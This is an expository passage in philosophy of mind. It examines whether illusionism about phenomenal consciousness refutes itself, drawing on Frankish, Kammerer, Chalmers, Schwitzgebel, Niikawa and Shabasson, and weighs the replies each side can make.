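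Leiter Reports (2018), a philosophy blog, published the objection that Strawson's test counts too many people as deniers. The test counts anyone who rejects qualia, understood as qualities of experience, including some philosophers of perception who think the quality you notice when you are in pain belongs to the damaged part of your body rather than to your experience. Sense-datum theorists, who held that we perceive inner objects with colours and shapes, might also count as deniers, although Strawson treats Bertrand Russell and C. D. Broad as allies.

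Dennett objected to the essay too, and he and Strawson disagreed even about what the deniers deny. Dennett said that consciousness exists but is not what most people think it is. It seems to many who reflect on consciousness that they are directly acquainted with special qualities, and he called this "a philosopher's illusion". If he is right, the mistake is a bad theory, and a person can hold a bad theory without anything having a felt appearance. That is a good defence against the charge of self-refutation, but it is hard to believe that only reflective people make the mistake, since someone with toothache who has never read any philosophy will say that the pain feels like something.

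### Representing a feeling without having one

Frankish accepts that the impression of a felt quality is not just a product of theory, so he needs a different answer. When illusionists say that someone seems to have a greenish experience, he explains, they mean that introspection *represents* the person as having one. On this view, a brain state can represent a greenish feel without having any feel, just as a weather map can represent rain without being wet. If seeming to have a greenish experience instead meant having an inner experience that feels just like one, then anyone who seemed to have a greenish experience would have one.

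The self-refutation argument therefore depends on the same ambiguity in "seems" that undermined the three-step argument. Step 1 states the illusionist's view only if "seems" refers to a propositional seeming or some other representation, but step 3 is close to a tautology only if "seem" refers to a phenomenal presentation.

A realist may object that only a state with a greenish feel could present something as greenish. Frankish denies this and holds that a representation gets its content from its causes and its function. He concedes that illusionists still face the major challenge of providing such an account of content. But they would face it anyway, and the self-refutation argument does not make it harder.

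Frankish also discusses a version based on retreating to safer claims. A woman who doubts that there is a green patch on the wall can say that there *seems* to be one. She can't go a step further and say that there seems to seem to be one, because her claim about seeming is already as cautious as it can be. Frankish agrees that we have no everyday procedure for correcting her. But being careful about the wall does not make her an authority on her own mind, any more than learning not to call the tie green made John in the necktie shop an expert on his visual impressions.

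He concedes to the realist that, for the person introspecting, correctly representing a feel is no different from representing a feel when there is none. So a realist who attends more closely to the smell of her coffee won't find anything that an illusionist has overlooked, and an illusionist can't discover in the same way that the feel is illusory.

### False belief or illusion

Critics often reply that "illusion" is the wrong word if seeming to have felt qualities is just judging that one has them. An illusion is a misleading appearance, as when one of two equal lines looks longer even to someone who has measured them. Someone who merely judges that he has felt qualities, when nothing appears to him, has a false belief, or perhaps a delusion.

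In *Phenomenal Consciousness*, a reply to Frankish's comments on one of his essays, Clark raises a similar complaint. Frankish had explained in those comments that when he says we have a "sense" of a qualitative character, he means that we are disposed to think and say that there is one. He added that felt qualities exist only in the way ghosts do, as things that people have beliefs about. Clark answers that seeming qualitative appears to require a quality. He also points to dreams and after-images. Frankish thinks that colours are physical properties of surfaces and lights, but when someone dreams of a red apple, there is no apple for the red to belong to. Clark suggests that the red is part of the content of the dream, and that this content is real even though the apple is not.

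Frankish can accept that a dream has a real content, since a belief in ghosts has one too. But the content of that belief isn't ghostly, and the content of a dream about a red apple need not be red or have a reddish feel. Clark differs from Frankish in claiming that experience presents its content in a qualitative format, and dreams do not show that Clark is right about this.

Some illusionists take a middle position, on which introspection misrepresents in the way perception does. You don't reason your way to the conclusion that your headache has a felt quality, and you can't drop the impression when you change your mind. On this view, the brain forms a picture of its own sensory states that is mostly accurate but exaggerates some feature. Frankish leaves room for such quasi-perceptual states, and mentions a related comparison by the psychologist Nicholas Humphrey. The Penrose triangle is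 a drawing of a solid object that could not exist in three dimensions, but Richard Gregory built an ungainly wooden-looking frame that matches the drawing when seen from exactly the right angle. Humphrey thinks the brain produces something similar, a state that is unremarkable to a neuroscientist but seems impossible to the person in it.

There is some reason to expect errors of this sort. An animal benefits from noticing that it is hungry, or that a smell resembles one that made it ill. It's less clear what the animal would gain from correctly representing the underlying nature of hunger or smells.

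The middle position explains why the impression persists, and so answers the complaint that illusionists are describing an ordinary false belief. It does not satisfy the realist, who will reply that Gregory's object *looks* like a triangle to the person at the right spot, and that this look is a felt appearance. The illusionist must deny that the look is felt, both for Gregory's object and for the two lines. As Frankish notes, it would be self-defeating to explain away the feel of experience by appealing to a real feel in introspection.

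### Why this illusion is so hard to accept

People who have measured the two lines easily accept that the difference between them is an illusion, but most people find it almost impossible to accept that consciousness is one. Kammerer (2019), himself an illusionist, thinks in *The illusion of conscious experience* that illusionists have neglected this contrast. He calls the problem of explaining it the illusion meta-problem.

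The contrast goes beyond how strongly people believe something. Kammerer is quite sure that he has two hands, yet he can easily imagine that he has none and is hallucinating them. He can't clearly imagine that it seems to him introspectively that he is experiencing red when he is not. Ordinary mistakes about experience are easier to imagine. We can understand how a frightened man might judge that ice on his skin feels hot, but we can't picture everything appearing to him exactly as if he felt heat while he feels none.

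Kammerer proposes that introspection relies on an innate folk theory of mind, which works automatically and which people can't inspect or switch off. On this theory, a thing appears to someone when it is matched by an inner state that resembles it. Suppose Julie sees a red rose. The folk theory holds that she is in whichever of her possible inner states most resembles a red rose's being there, and that this state is her experience of the rose. She could be in the same state without a rose, so we can easily understand how she might hallucinate one. The result is different when the thing that appears is an experience:

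1. For it to appear to Julie that she is having an experience of a red rose, she must be in the inner state that most resembles an experience of a red rose.
2. Nothing resembles an experience of a red rose more than an experience of a red rose does.
3. So if it appears to her that she is having the experience, she is having it.

The same reasoning works in reverse. If Julie is having the experience, she is in the state that most resembles it, so it appears to her that she is having it. The folk theory therefore implies that experiences are self-intimating and that their appearances are infallible, so neither has to be discovered.

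Kammerer thinks the folk theory is false and that nothing in the brain fits its description of an experience. He recommends another concept of appearance, on which something appears to be so when a person is briefly disposed to believe it and her other beliefs can't remove that disposition. In this functional sense, phenomenal consciousness can appear to exist without existing. In the folk sense, he says, it does not even seem to us that we are phenomenally conscious. So he can accept step 3 in the folk sense but must then reject step 1, which is surprising for an illusionist.

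Kammerer offers no experimental evidence, and claims only to have shown how the difficulty could arise if illusionism were true. He points out that folk theories can be badly wrong. Folk physics includes a force of sucking, which vacuum cleaners supposedly use, and an inner impetus that keeps a thrown ball moving. The realist has a simpler explanation of why we can't conceive of a gap between seeming to have an experience and having one, which is that there is no gap. Psychologists could perhaps test whether people's concept of experience works as Kammerer describes, for instance by asking young children whether someone could seem to herself to be in pain and not be, but the answers would not show whether anything fits the concept.

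### The meta-problem

Kammerer notes that Chalmers discusses the same puzzle under the name "resistance problem". Chalmers treats it as part of the meta-problem of why people say and think that they are conscious. Saying and thinking are things that brains do, at least if thinking is a matter of function, so the meta-problem looks like one of the easy problems.

Whether a solution would undermine belief in phenomenal consciousness depends on whether its explanation includes phenomenal consciousness. In the early twentieth century, many people believed that fairies lived in the English village of Cottingley because they had seen photographs of them. Once we know that the fairies in the photographs were cardboard cut-outs, the photographs give us no reason to believe in fairies. People also believe in craters on the far side of the Moon because of photographs, but the explanation of those photographs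 includes the craters.

Frankish takes a debunking argument from Chalmers's 1996 book. If we can fully explain people's belief in something by causes unconnected to it, we have reason to discount the belief. A zombie's claims to be conscious have the same physical causes as ours, so if consciousness is not physical, our claims are no evidence that we have it. Chalmers acknowledges the argument's force but does not accept its conclusion.

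A realist who thinks that feelings are brain states is in a better position, because those brain states could be among the causes of what we say. The explanation of what we say would then include the feelings, even if it described them only in neurological terms. Frankish objects that it would include nothing an illusionist denies. Many materialists already say that introspection misrepresents feelings as private, indescribable and unrelated to anything else. Frankish asks what is left of the feel without these features, and doubts that materialists can describe anything more than a quasi-phenomenal property. The realist can fairly answer that she doesn't have to describe the feel in other terms to be right that it exists. But then her reason for believing in it has to come from somewhere other than the explanation.

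Chalmers says our certainty that we are conscious comes from acquaintance with our experience, not from our judgements about it. Frankish objects that although this protects consciousness from doubt, our thoughts and reports could never share that certainty, because they rely on fallible representations.

Niikawa suggests a mechanism that might avoid this. Suppose a feeling is a neural state, and the brain has a monitor that contains that state as one of its parts. The monitor could not signal "I have a feeling" unless the feeling were there, since the monitor would be incomplete without it. Frankish is sceptical of this kind of view, because putting iron filings into a symbol would not make it a symbol for iron. Niikawa's monitor differs from that symbol because it can't work without the state it contains. But even a perfect monitor would show only that the signal always comes with the neural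 state. An illusionist would accept this and call the state quasi-phenomenal.

### The innocent definition again

Schwitzgebel's definition by example picks out the most obvious feature that experiences such as pains and dreams share and that digestion lacks. Frankish replied that the definition is too innocent to exclude illusionism. He can agree that the examples share an important feature and hold that this feature is quasi-phenomenal.

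Suppose a villager teaches a visitor the word "haunted" by example, saying that the old rectory and the inn are haunted and the new supermarket is not. The visitor finds that the rectory and the inn both have draughts and creaking floors. If "haunted" refers to whatever these two buildings share, then there are haunted buildings, and they are draughty. But if it refers to the feature that villagers find obvious in them, a ghost, then no building is haunted.

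Frankish's reply is like the first of these readings. Kammerer, in a later paper on defining consciousness and denying its existence, defends the bolder position that an illusionist can accept an innocent definition and still deny that anything fits it. His theory of introspection suggests how this could be true. Someone who follows the examples has to use her own concept of experience to see what they share. If that concept contains a false folk theory, she may pick out something that doesn't exist, even though the theory is not part of the definition. Schwitzgebel can answer that "whatever feature is most obvious here" is not a theory, and that if a folk theory has misdescribed the feature, we should correct the theory rather than deny that the feature exists. That seems more natural in the case of pain, just as people kept believing in the Sun when they learned that it does not go round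 the Earth.

Niikawa concludes from a survey of definitions that the whole dispute is terminological. Both sides accept that there is some way a person feels when she has a headache, and no way she feels when a hair falls out. On his analysis, they disagree about whether "phenomenal consciousness" should mean something different from any physical or functional property. Illusionists include this difference in the definition and then reasonably doubt that anything meets it, while realists leave it out. He still does not think the dispute is trivial, because researchers have to choose a meaning.

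The diagnosis probably fits some of the people involved, but it does not fit Frankish very well. He denies that experiences have any felt qualities, even physical ones. He also thinks that "what it is like" has two senses. An experience can be like something for a creature because it has a real feel, or merely because the creature represents it to itself. In the second sense, there is something it is like to be a zombie. So when he agrees that there is some way a headache feels, he may share only the realist's words.

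### Is realism the incoherent view?

Shabasson directs the charge of incoherence back at realists. He argues that they have to say how an experience is related to the subject's awareness of it, and that every answer fails. He uses the example of the machine that makes a woman aware of her agony as pleasure to argue against the view that this awareness can be mistaken.

He argues that if experiences could occur without any awareness of them, nobody would have reason to care about them. He imagines a choice between two anaesthetics for knee surgery. The old one prevents pain, and the new one allows pain but prevents the patient from being aware of it. He thinks the choice would clearly make no difference to the patient. If awareness occurred without any experience, it would not be awareness of anything.

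The remaining view, which the self-refutation argument suggests, is that experience always comes with infallible awareness. Shabasson objects that this would make any definition of experience circular, because part of what makes a state an experience would be that its subject knows it to be one. He compares this with defining a cow as an animal that Prince Charles knows to be a cow. To find out whether Wendy is a cow, we would have to find out whether the prince knows that she is, and he can know it only if she is.

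The cow definition is useless, but the argument has a gap, because a property that something must have need not be part of its definition. For example, we define a triangle on a flat surface by its three straight sides, and it follows that its angles add up to 180 degrees. A realist could likewise say that an experience is a state with a certain nature, and that the subject's knowledge of it follows from that nature. She would still have to say what the nature is, which nobody has done, but that doesn't make the definition circular. The argument about anaesthetics is also weaker than it looks. Many people would choose the old drug, and those who agree with Block about the unnoticed drill will think there is good reason to.

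Shabasson claims that illusionism avoids these difficulties because it replaces experiences with sensory states, which scientists can define without mentioning anyone's awareness of them. A sensory state can then occur unnoticed, and awareness can misrepresent it, without paradox. This is an advantage for a theory of what people report. Realists will say that illusionism avoids the difficulties only by leaving out the experiences that caused them.

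### What each side has to grant

A view refutes itself only if its own claims imply that it is false. Illusionists accept step 1 of the argument, and perhaps step 2, but they have no reason to accept step 3 in the sense the realist needs. They would have to grant that whenever it seems to someone that something is so, there is a felt appearance.

The realist could try to show that no system of representations, however rich, could amount to things' seeming some way to somebody. If she succeeded, she would have refuted functionalism in general and would no longer need the argument from seeming. She could also say, with Strawson, that she is more certain that she is in pain, in the full felt sense, than she could be of any premise in an argument against it. This is a respectable way to reason, and people often use it when a sceptic tells them that they may not have hands. It gives her a reason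 to reject illusionism, but not one that illusionists already accept. If she defends her certainty by appealing to acquaintance, she also has to explain how acquaintance can affect what she believes and says.

The illusionist must grant that the argument succeeds if introspection has any feel of its own. He therefore has to explain the vividness of a toothache, and why people care so much about it, using only states that have no feel at all. Frankish does not claim that anyone has yet done this. If Kammerer is right about the ordinary meaning of "seem", the illusionist must also stop saying that consciousness seems to exist, in the ordinary sense. He can say instead that people are disposed to believe that they are phenomenally conscious, and that no argument removes this disposition.
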